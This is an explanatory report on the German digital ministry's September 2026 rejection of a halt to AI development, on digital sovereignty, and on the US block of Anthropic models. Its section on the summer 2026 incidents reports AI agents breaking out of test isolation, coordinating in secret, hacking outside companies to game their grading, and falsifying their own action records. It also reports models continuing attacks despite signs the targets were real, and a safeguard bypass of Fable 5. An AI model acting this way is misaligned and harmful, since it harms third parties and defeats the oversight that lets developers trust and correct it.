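# Germany's digital ministry and the call to slow AI development, September 2026

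## Background: the ministry, digital sovereignty and the AI incidents of summer 2026

On 14 September 2026 a spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry said that halting AI development was not a viable option for Europe because it needed more AI development and innovation to strengthen its digital sovereignty, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*). The spokesperson was responding to leading AI developers who had called for a slower pace, above all Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, who had published an essay on the subject two days earlier. Those who agree with Amodei think that safety work needs time to catch up with the most capable systems. Critics in Europe fear that a slower pace would protect the American companies that already lead.

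### The digital ministry

Chancellor Friedrich Merz created Germany's first digital ministry, the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and State Modernisation (BMDS, from its German initials), on 6 May 2025. He did so with a decree that redistributed responsibilities across the government, the *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025) in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's federal law gazette. The first minister, Karsten Wildberger, came from company management, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). He still held the post in November 2026, when Euronews published *Wildberger discusses Europe's AI race with the US and China* (2026).

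Merz formed the ministry from parts of the Chancellery and five ministries. The economics ministry gave up the digital economy and digital sovereignty, which the decree listed separately. The justice ministry gave up the lead on Germany's implementation of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The digital industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the arrangement and included AI among the subjects that had moved to the new ministry. A year later the ministry's organisation chart, the BMDS's *Organigramm* (2026), showed one unit for AI, another for the digital economy and digital sovereignty, and further units for computing infrastructure, European digital policy and multilateral digital policy.

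Most of the policy instruments for building AI are outside the digital ministry. Under the same decree, the research ministry is responsible for the government's high-tech agenda, the development of digital technologies, the innovation agency SPRIND and the "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI. In May 2026 the Green group in parliament asked the government what the digital ministry had achieved in its first year. In its reply, published by the Deutscher Bundestag as *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the government called private AI computing capacity a business decision for companies and not a primary concern of the state.

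The ministry's strongest power is over the federal government's own IT spending. Federal authorities need its approval for IT projects that cost at least €500,000 a year or €3 million over their lifetime, or that serve strategic tasks. Defence, the police and security services, and the tax administration are exempt. By the end of March 2026 the ministry had reviewed more than 200 projects, attached comments or conditions to over 50 and refused a few. AI was one of its priorities when it checked the spending plans for 2027.

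The EU sets the rules on AI through its AI Act, in force since August 2024. The European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while national authorities oversee most uses of AI in their own markets. Wildberger is responsible for national oversight in Germany and wants to keep it small. He promised "a lean AI oversight structure clearly focused on the needs of the economy", as Kaufmann (2026) reported in the Deutsche Welle article *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*. The ministry could therefore neither halt AI development in Europe nor order more of it. Its statement of 14 September matters mainly as a sign of what Germany will argue for in the EU and in the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies.

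### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is, roughly, the ability of a state or region to build, choose and control the digital technology it depends on. Merz has called it, with regard to AI, "a truly existential question", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*. In May 2026 the German government told parliament that its ministries were still working on a revised definition of the term and a description of the goal. The results were to go to a task force that Germany and France had set up in connection with a summit in Berlin in November 2025. The BMDS's web page for that meeting, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*, describes the aim as an "independent, secure and innovation-friendly digital future for Europe" but gives no test for whether a country has reached it.

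Bitkom's definition is firmer. Its head, Bernhard Rohleder, told Kaufmann that a country is digitally sovereign if it has "substantial capabilities in key technologies" and can decide independently which countries supply the technologies it does not develop itself. A country could therefore import a great deal of its technology and still meet this definition.

In the argument about AI the term covers three abilities, and a country can have one of them without the others.

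- **Owning the capability.** Europe would have the companies, engineers and computing centres to build strong AI itself. The usual example is the French developer Mistral AI, which in September 2025 announced investments of about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion. The German government hopes that European models will establish themselves in the long run and reduce dependence on the United States and China, according to a news report of July 2026, *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026).
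- **Secure access to someone else's capability.** A hospital or a ministry that rents an American model needs to know that the supply will not stop. In mid-June 2026 Anthropic announced that, on the orders of the US government, it would deny all foreign users access to its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A customer can reduce this risk without building anything, for instance by keeping several suppliers or by running a model on its own machines.
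- **Setting the rules.** The EU can bind foreign companies through the AI Act because they want European customers. This gives it influence over products that it could not make itself, but no means of obtaining a product that a foreign company or government decides to withhold.

Rohleder's definition of sovereignty covers capability and access but not rule-making, and he also wants less regulation of AI companies. Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence puts more weight on control over data and infrastructure, transparency and compliance with the rules than on whether Mistral can soon overtake the Americans. The digital ministry's powers are strongest over rules, through its role in the AI Act, and over access, through federal purchasing. They are weakest over building capability, the kind of sovereignty its spokesperson appealed to in September.

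### Terms from AI development

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were frontier models.

Developers of frontier models mostly keep them on servers they control and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable machines can then run and adapt the model, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

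Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models. People often express it as the electricity that the machines draw. The German government cited to parliament a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that German demand for AI computing will triple from 1.6 gigawatts in 2025 to 4.8 gigawatts in 2030, but added that all such forecasts are highly uncertain.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If that share became large enough, each generation of models could speed up the development of the next.

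### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and for that purpose had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems, where the company's security team detected and stopped them. In a statement of 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

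The fullest outside account comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days, without payment from the company. METR published the results on 26 August as a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR found agents that joined in although they had recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

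The agents were trying to get a good mark. The designers had mistakenly made some of the exercises impossible to solve, and agents given those exercises looked for a way to pass anyway. They worked out the answers quickly but expected the automatic marking system to check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated.

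In July, OpenAI had given a slightly different account, writing that the models broke in to get the test solutions. METR's version deserves more weight because it came a month later and is based on about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' work. But OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and there was so much material that METR left much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a test result, with no sign of a larger aim.

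Anthropic began its own review after OpenAI's disclosure, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking exercises, and it later found a fourth, from January. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

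Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer study, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned, or contrary to their developers' intentions. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and continued their task at the risk of doing harm. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment, unlike in OpenAI's cases.

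More reports followed in August. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 actions in its July tests in which models tried to compromise real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular, an outside testing firm, accidentally gave it internet access. In May, Google's Gemini model had guessed login details and entered three websites during another Irregular test. The public learned of this only on 18 September, from a Wall Street Journal report that The Straits Times carried as *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). That was four days after the German statement, so the case played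 no part in the debate the ministry was answering.

How much these incidents prove about the models depends on how the models reached the internet. Reuters pointed out in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that configuration errors gave the models access at Anthropic and Meta, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out on their own. Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but the isolation failed. In September, the ministry's spokesperson spoke of an entirely new kind of threat from AI systems that break out of test environments and reach other systems by themselves. Of the cases public by then, OpenAI's fits that description best.

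Anthropic gave the difficulty of testing for such behaviour as one reason to slow frontier development. In an interview on 30 July, Wildberger had already drawn another lesson from the OpenAI case, saying that Europe needed stronger safeguards and greater self-sufficiency in AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026).

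## What the ministry said on 14 September 2026

The digital ministry responded twice to Amodei's essay, which appeared on Saturday, 12 September. The next day, a ministry spokesperson gave its view to the French news agency AFP, and the business news site Unternehmen-Heute published AFP's report at 14:45 under the title *Gefahren durch KI*. On Monday, a spokesperson repeated most of that view, and Reuters, Anadolu and the German agency dts reported the remarks. The ministry's position therefore dates from 13 September, although the reports that spread it abroad are from the 14th.

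It is unclear whether the spokesperson made the Monday statement at a press conference or in writing. Government spokespeople regularly take journalists' questions in Berlin on Mondays, and Reuters' report was in circulation by early afternoon, which would fit a press conference. The spokesperson's words in the dts report, *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026), also open like a spoken reply, with "Das sehen wir für Europa als nicht" (roughly, "For Europe, we see that as not"). But Anadolu Ajansı mentions only a statement, without naming an occasion, and a written answer sent to several agencies could have led to the same reports. The spokesperson made the Sunday remarks directly to AFP.

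### The statement, point by point

On Sunday the ministry regarded a halt to AI development in Europe "kritisch und als nicht gangbaren Weg" (critically, and as an impassable path). On Monday Reuters quoted the spokesperson directly. In the fullest version of that report, 凤凰网's Chinese-language *德国数字部：停止AI发展对欧洲不可行 有效监管需中美参与* (2026), the spokesperson said that the ministry did not consider halting development a viable option for Europe. "Not viable" is a fair rendering of "nicht gangbar", but it omits "kritisch", which expresses disapproval as well as doubt that a halt would work.

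The ministry gave digital sovereignty as its reason on both days. On Monday it said that strengthening Europe's sovereignty needs more AI development and innovation. The spokesperson had told AFP that strengthening digital sovereignty was a declared aim of the federal government, and that advancing AI development in Europe was part of it. AI would be decisive for future competitiveness, the spokesperson said, so Germany needed more expertise of its own and wide use of AI in business, society and the state. This covers both building AI and using it, although a country can use AI widely while buying all of it abroad.

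The spokesperson said the ministry was following AI worldwide very closely and took the leading developers' warnings seriously. Systems that break out of test environments, the spokesperson said, posed an entirely new kind of threat that would need new policy. On Sunday the spokesperson had also mentioned systems that find unknown vulnerabilities on their own, which fits OpenAI's July incident.

The reports from Monday do not specify the new policy. AFP's report from the day before describes one concrete measure, a national AI safety institute called AISI Deutschland, which the government was still setting up. The institute is meant to work closely with its British and French counterparts to identify security risks early and determine what the government could do about them.

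AFP also reported an argument missing from the accounts of Monday's statement. The spokesperson said "passive regulation" was not enough to recognise the risks of advanced AI in time, and that Germany had to use, research and master the technology itself to see dangers coming and make its own systems safer. This is a second reason for more AI development, separate from sovereignty, and it bears directly on the dispute with Amodei, who wants capabilities to grow more slowly so that safety work can catch up. In the ministry's view, a country that develops less AI also learns less about how to protect itself. The two claims can both be true, because the expertise needed to examine a dangerous model differs from the ability to build a stronger one, a distinction the spokesperson did not make.

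The last part of the statement concerned international rules. Wildberger supported creating independent international oversight of AI, according to AFP. On Monday the spokesperson added that effective regulation would need both the United States and China, and named the G7 as the forum for raising the matter. AFP reported that Germany wanted to raise it there, Anadolu reported that it was going to, and according to the Chinese account of Reuters' report, it was already doing so. China is not a member of the G7, and none of the three accounts explains how talks there would involve China.

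Amodei had also proposed embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with employee-like access to AI companies. Reuters mentioned the proposal, but the ministry's reported remarks contain no response to it. The closest is Wildberger's support for international oversight, which is different from placing assessors inside companies.

### A halt or a slowdown?

Amodei had asked for a slowdown, and the news agencies disagree about whether the ministry rejected that or only a halt. The agency dts reported that the government opposed "Drosselung" (throttling), which describes a slowdown. AFP and Reuters reported that it rejected a halt. A short story by the Danish agency Ritzau, published by B.T. as *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026), referred to both a slowdown and a halt.

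| Report | What Amodei asked for | What the ministry rejected | Where the wording of the rejection appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, 13 September, in Unternehmen-Heute | Throttling ("Drosselung") | A halt ("Stopp") | AFP's paraphrase |
| Reuters, 14 September, in 凤凰网 | Slowing down | A halt | Direct quotation |
| dts, 14 September | Throttling ("drosseln") | Throttling ("Drosselung") | Headline |
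| Anadolu Ajansı, 14 September | A slowdown | A halt | Anadolu's paraphrase |
| Ritzau, 14 September, in B.T. | A slower pace | A limitation, then a halt | Headline and opening sentence, then direct quotation |

Ritzau, working from Reuters' report, broadened the spokesperson's statement. Its headline and first sentence say Germany rejects a "limitation" of AI development, which is Ritzau's own word, while the quotation that follows has the spokesperson rejecting a halt. Something similar probably happened at dts, which used the same verb for the American companies' proposal and for what the government opposed.

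The dts reading could still be right. In the dts quotation, the spokesperson rejects only "das" ("that"), whose meaning depends on the journalist's question. If the journalist asked whether Europe should slow down, the spokesperson rejected a slowdown. AFP's "Stopp" does not rule this out, because it falls outside AFP's quotation marks, which cover only the spokesperson's judgment ("kritisch und als nicht gangbaren Weg"). The direct quotation that refers to a halt comes from Reuters, and its wording may reflect a translator's choice.

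On balance, the evidence suggests that the ministry was opposing a halt rather than a slowdown. Reuters attributed the word "halt" to the spokesperson. AFP, which had spoken to the ministry separately a day earlier, used "Drosselung" for Amodei's request and "Stopp" for what the ministry opposed, a few sentences apart, so it probably meant different things by the two words. Anadolu made the same distinction, although it presented the remark as a reply to calls for a slowdown. Its report also contrasts Europe's need for more development with a "short-term pause", a phrase that does not appear in the AFP or Reuters accounts and may be Anadolu's own gloss.

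If so, the ministry rejected something Amodei had not proposed. The spokesperson may have used the word loosely or found the more extreme idea easier to reject. Either way, the statement gives no explicit position on a slowdown.

The statement suggests that the ministry would oppose a slowdown in Europe, since it wants more AI development there. But both versions of the statement are about Europe, and the frontier models that Amodei wrote about come mainly from American companies. The spokesperson did not say whether Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down while Europe builds up its own industry, and a German official could consistently support both the American slowdown and the European expansion. The headline "Germany rejects a slowdown" therefore overstates what the ministry said, though it is a reasonable guess at the ministry's position on European companies.

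### Jarzombek's remarks

Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat like Wildberger, is the ministry's parliamentary state secretary, a member of parliament who supports the minister politically. He told Westdeutscher Rundfunk, a public broadcaster in Cologne, that Europe concentrated too much on regulation in developing AI. He said the EU's AI Act was very complicated and had not brought developers to Europe. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) reported his remarks online at 00:16 on 15 September, so he probably gave the interview on Monday, 14 September. According to the report's headline, the government takes the warnings about AI very seriously.

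Other coverage that morning emphasised Europe's position in the AI race. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026), Jarzombek warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and risked becoming a spectator. He also wanted companies to invest more in AI computing centres, which the newspaper presented as a question of sovereignty.

Jarzombek's remarks on regulation were sharper than the spokesperson's statement. The spokesperson had called passive regulation insufficient, which leaves room for the rules Europe already has. Jarzombek criticised the main European law, the AI Act, by name, and his own ministry is responsible for overseeing it in Germany. His evidence was thin. Developers did not come to Europe after the Act, so it failed to attract them, but this does not show that it kept them away, since computing power, capital and customers also influence where a company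 settles. The Act is also meant to regulate AI in the European market, so its success does not depend only on how many developers move there.

Wildberger himself stressed a different point on the same day. In an interview with the Funke newspaper group, he called for international rules to keep AI under human control, as Deutschlandfunk reported in *Wildberger fordert internationale Regeln für KI* (2026). The two men's positions are compatible, since one can want lighter European rules and stronger worldwide ones, and the ministry seems to want both. But this would leave Europe relying on an agreement that did not yet exist, with two governments it could not compel to sign.

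Jarzombek made the case for worldwide rules more openly on 17 September, on the radio station of the Berlin public broadcaster rbb. He said there was no single, simple solution to the dangers of AI. He gave the extreme example of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that arises in the United States and takes over the whole internet, and said no European law could stop it. He then pointed to Wildberger's efforts for international monitoring and regulation, according to rbb's press release, *Bundesdigitalministerium*.

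The tone was softer than in the earlier interview. Jarzombek spoke about protection from AI, where he had previously spoken about Europe falling behind, and he was frank about how little Europe could do alone. But he conceded nothing on a halt or a slowdown. He did not mention that a law that is useless against a superintelligence may still work against ordinary failures, such as a company that tests its models carelessly or sells an unsafe product in Europe. His example also weakens the ministry's own argument as much as it weakens the case for the AI Act, because it is hard to see how a stronger German AI industry would stop a system of that kind if it escaped in America. An agreement that prevents anyone from building such a system unsafely would help, and that is closer to Amodei's concern than to the call for more European development.

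### What standing the statement had

The spokesperson told AFP that strengthening digital sovereignty was the government's declared aim, but presented the view that a halt was not a workable path as the ministry's. dts attributed the answer to the federal government as a whole, although it was not a cabinet decision and did not bind anyone.

The spokesperson was stating a position the ministry already held, one that matched Wildberger's July interview in Asharq Al-Awsat. In early November, Merz said that Germany and Europe must build their own AI more quickly, as Stanciuc reported. Around the same time, Wildberger presented "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", a paper containing AI goals and measures that the federal ministries had agreed on. In *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group in Berlin, judged it more of a report than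 a real strategy.

The statement was not an EU position either, though B.T. opened its story by saying that Germany was objecting on Europe's behalf. Two days later the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, took a different line. President Trump had shown little sympathy for the developers' warnings, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) presented von der Leyen as opposing him on slowing the pace. By 17 September the discussion in Brussels had moved on to whether she could keep her promise, the subject of Euronews' *Kann die EU KI wirklich bremsen, trotz von der Leyens Versprechen?* (2026). Her view carries more weight in practice here than Berlin's because the Commission supervises the model developers.

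## The ministry's case: independence requires building AI

The spokesperson gave the ministry's reasoning in a few sentences in September, but German ministers had been making the case at greater length since 2025. At its strongest, their argument has four steps:

1. Dependence on foreign AI is dangerous, because a foreign company or government can withdraw it.
2. Only AI capability of its own frees Europe from that danger.
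3. A halt would end Europe's effort to gain such capability.
4. A halt is therefore not a viable option for Europe.

The third step is hard to dispute. Europe cannot build stronger models while banning their development, and even a worldwide halt would leave it relying on the American models it rents today. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous this reliance is and whether building is the only remedy. The ministers' best evidence of the danger comes from June 2026, when the US government blocked access to two American models.

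### The American block of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and repair software weaknesses. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it in a letter.

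Although the order was aimed at foreigners, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. Its older models stayed available. The government first allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

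The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, so its account needs some caution. Whoever was right, German users lost the product because of a dispute between an American company and its government in which they had no part.

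The practical damage was probably small, because customers had been using Fable 5 for three days and could return to whatever they had used the week before. The episode so gives little idea of what would happen to a hospital or a tax office that had organised its work around a model for years and then lost it. It does show that the US government can cut off foreigners' access to a commercial model within hours, over the open objection of the company that sells it.

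The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* for Deutsche Welle. A German customer who switched from one American supplier to the other could have met the same obstacle twice. The settlement with Anthropic did not limit what the government may do next time, and Anthropic promised it expanded early access to future models that matter for national security. The headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, in Fortune, called the result a "fragile truce".

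The danger is greatest in computer security. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If attackers obtained a comparable tool while German defenders had lost theirs, they could do serious damage even in 18 days. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt made roughly this point on 16 June, when journalists asked about the block. He said it helps to be able to shape new technology, and that otherwise "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims", as DPA reported in *Minister* (2026).

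Wildberger responded the next day at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, where he and the French economy minister, Roland Lescure, called on Europe to build technological sovereignty quickly. He said the suspension had shown that "rules can change overnight", and that sovereignty meant still being able to act when they did. Davies reports in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* that he also described sovereignty as "openness from a position of strength" and said it had nothing to do with isolation. He mentioned two German projects, a sovereign cloud and a plan to quadruple the country's AI computing capacity by 2030. Lescure called the audience's worries about AI's risks healthy but warned against being guided by fear.

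### From partnership to self-sufficiency

Wildberger had been much calmer eight months earlier. In October 2025 he told Reuters that Germany and the EU had to become players in the digital market rather than only customers, but that digital sovereignty "doesn't mean protectionism". He said American companies were far ahead in AI and Germany would need them as partners. He also said German companies should be able to choose, for instance, where to store their data and who runs the infrastructure. Asked about the worry that President Trump could suddenly end transatlantic cooperation, he answered that American companies were still interested in doing business abroad, according to Rinke and Murray, in *EU need for 'digital sovereignty' does not mean protectionism, German minister says*.

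The June block showed that this answer was incomplete, because Anthropic complied with the order despite its strong interest in doing business abroad. The choices Wildberger had listed would not have helped either. The order applied to people by nationality, wherever they were, so a German company that kept all its data in Germany would have lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else.

In November 2025 the German government held a sovereignty summit with France. The Bundesregierung's official account, *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*, named investment in key technologies and stronger European products as the way to depend less on others. On 20 March 2026 Wildberger presented the bill that puts the EU's AI Act into effect in Germany. He told parliament that Germany must not simply adopt, use and buy AI: "Wir müssen selbst bauen" (we must build it ourselves). The government's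 bulletin printed the speech as *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

He also gave two reasons unrelated to a sudden loss of access. He said that the values developers build into AI determine whose interests it serves and whose power it strengthens, and that other countries will set the standards if Germany tries to regulate away every risk in advance. But he still argued for safety, saying "Sicherheit ist kein Bremsklotz. Sicherheit ist unser Burggraben" (roughly, "Safety is not a brake. Safety is our moat"). He expected trustworthiness to become the deciding competitive advantage in health care, public administration and industry.

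Wildberger's opening story in the speech supports his argument less well than he seems to have thought. A Munich founder had developed an AI system that made production up to 20% more efficient. Her first customer was a US company, because the legal framework there was quicker and the system easier to introduce. She had already built her product in Germany but lacked a German buyer. Her experience is a reason for simpler rules and faster adoption, but it is little evidence that Germany needs to develop frontier models.

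On 7 July, less than a week after Fable 5 came back, the government still described European models as a long-term hope (*Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle*). Wildberger spoke more urgently in an interview on 30 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He said it was "five minutes to midnight" and that Europe should aim for systems able to compete at the frontier. He called the incident very alarming and asked how far people could still control such systems. He also wanted more data centres and wondered why so few European companies were investing in them. He conceded that energy was more expensive in Germany than in some other markets, but said "good money can still be made", according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

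Wildberger concluded from the incident that both stronger safeguards and self-sufficiency were needed. The incident plainly supports the call for safeguards. It is weaker evidence for self-sufficiency, because the failure happened inside an American company's own test and a European rival to OpenAI would not have prevented it. A European developer running similar tests could make the same mistakes.

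His better argument was that Europeans have little insight into what foreign models can do. A government can send inspectors to a frontier developer on its own territory, but governments also have other ways to gain insight. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic launched it, and the institute Germany was setting up in September could seek the same arrangement.

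The government has set targets for its ambition. An AI roadmap under its Hightech Agenda Deutschland provides for at least three European frontier laboratories that develop their own models, apparently by 2028. By 2030, public authorities are to be a large and dependable buyer (an "anchor customer") of German and European AI applications.

### The government's line in November 2026

Chancellor Merz said on 2 November at the Digital Summit, the government's digital policy conference in Berlin, that Germany must "at all costs, avoid becoming entirely dependent on third parties" and should aim to develop and run its own technology along the whole supply chain, from hardware to software. Stanciuc also quotes him as admitting that this would take an enormous effort. *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), from the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, quotes a stronger claim by Merz: "Nur wenn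 wir Spitzenreiter sind, können wir souverän sein" (only if we are front-runners can we be sovereign).

These standards are very different. Germany could meet the modest aim fairly soon, since a country that buys from several suppliers in several countries is not entirely dependent on any of them. But no German government could promise to lead the world along the whole supply chain. Merz seemed to know this, since he also spoke of working with like-minded governments and named Canada and France.

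In one passage of the speech, Merz talked about how politicians should respond to the pace of AI. He did not ask developers to slow down, though the passage could sound like a step towards Amodei's position. AI often develops faster than politicians can act, but Merz saw this as no reason for haste at any price, according to the news portal freenet.de in *Merz* (2026). He said that the rhythm of politics was the rhythm of human life. At the same event he announced more infrastructure and computing capacity for AI, the agency dts reported in *Digitalgipfel* (2026). The government's AI task force said in a report published that day that Germany had at most 18 months to take the main decisions before it fell behind, according to Leisegang (2026) in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary on netzpolitik.org.

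Wildberger kept to the same themes in an interview with Euronews, which presented it on 18 November as a conversation about whether Europe could catch up with the United States and China. The German version, *Digitalminister Wildberger* (2026), appeared the next day under the headline that Europe had to catch up. It also covered German computing capacity and digital sovereignty.

The position therefore did not change after September, though the government did become more open about using American models in the meantime. It described a "dual strategy" of developing its own models while German companies continued to work with foreign ones. Leisegang regards this as a retreat from the summit of November 2025, where Merz and French President Macron had argued energetically for more independence from the United States and China. The tone had certainly retreated, but the policy was hardly new,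 since Wildberger had said a month before the summit that Germany would need American companies as partners. The larger change over the year was in urgency, from talk of a growth market in which Germany should take part to talk of an 18-month deadline.

### The critics at the Digital Summit

The digital rights and open-source groups that criticised the summit also want Germany to be more independent. They complain that the government pursues industrial policy in the name of sovereignty, and that this makes Germany more dependent on large American companies.

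The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie pointed out that the measures from the previous year's summit were mostly economic, such as the "EU AI Champions Initiative", and that the German government tended to push for deregulation in Brussels. Leisegang added that weaker data protection would mainly benefit the American and Chinese companies that already dominate the market.

Several observers agreed that critics had barely been heard. Menhard (2026) wrote in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, an article for the media service of the Catholic news agency KNA, that the organisers had either not invited civil society groups or moved them to side events. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, told her that a summit almost entirely about AI left too little room for basic questions, such as how easily people can reach a public authority online and whether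 it protects their privacy.

Menhard's most useful criticism is that neither Wildberger nor his colleagues explained what made AI sovereign, though the summit's motto promised "secure, sovereign and competitive AI". The word could mean models developed in Europe, or open-source models from anywhere, which users can run and change themselves. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, argued for the second meaning, saying that only open-source models and applications give users full control. She also noted that software companies have built AI deep into established programs and operating systems, so many users never really choose a model.

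The sale of Aleph Alpha shows why the definition of sovereignty matters. In October 2025 Wildberger named the German company, along with Mistral AI and the translation company DeepL, as proof that Europe could produce world leaders. Germany later formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Canada, and the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha. Menhard counts the sale against the government because Cohere is a private company that does not publish its models as open source. A Canadian owner may be acceptable if sovereignty means having a choice beyond the United States, but if it means German or European ownership, Germany has lost one of Wildberger's three examples.

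The critics had already objected in October, when the government presented foreign investment pledges at the "Invest in Germany" summit. The economy ministry put the total at more than €225 billion, from companies including Amazon and Nvidia. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026), Markus Beckedahl and Joris Leander Kanowski concluded that the government had largely given up on digital sovereignty. In *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, written the same day, Beckedahl (2026) argued that the €16 billion Amazon promised for the coming year was close to what it already spent in Germany every year. He also wrote that Nvidia was tying German start-ups into its own products by investing in them.

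He gave no figure for Amazon's earlier spending, and neither he nor the group measured whether dependence had grown. The claim is still plausible, because Amazon's data centres add computing power in Germany without putting it under German control. *Ergebnisse des letzten Digitalgipfels* (Bergt, 2026), an article in the newspaper taz, was milder. It reported criticism of how the government had carried out its 2025 promises, and its headline referred to "a bit of digital sovereignty".

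The government's answer is the dual strategy of developing European models while German companies use the foreign ones they need to stay competitive until the European models are good enough. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. If German companies gave up American models now, they would lose productivity and Germany would still have no model of its own.

However, companies adapt to the tools they use. Every year with American models makes a later switch more expensive, so a temporary solution can become permanent by default. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie says this has been happening for decades. A convincing reply would need to specify when a European model should be able to replace an American one, and for which tasks. The roadmap's three laboratories are a start, but they may not produce a competitive model, and Leisegang notes that the government is spending only a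 fraction of what American companies invest.

Wildberger's own reply at the summit was weaker. He assigned the doubters to a "Team Nein" and invited everyone to join his "Team Ja", according to Menhard. That may work against people who think AI is useless, but it does not answer Horstmann, who wants Germany to use AI that it can control.

### Does independence require more development?

Horstmann's position also exposes a gap in the ministry's argument. The ministry argues that Europe needs its own capability and therefore more AI development. Whether that follows depends on which kind of sovereignty the ministry means.

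If sovereignty means owning the capability, it does require building AI, since nobody acquires a strong model without developing one. But a new Amazon data centre near Berlin, or an American chatbot in a ministry, would count as AI progress in the statistics without making Germany more independent. The weaknesses that the Ifo economics institute found, including a shortage of skills, a small high-tech sector and continued reliance on paper, would also slow a European effort, however strongly the government supported it.

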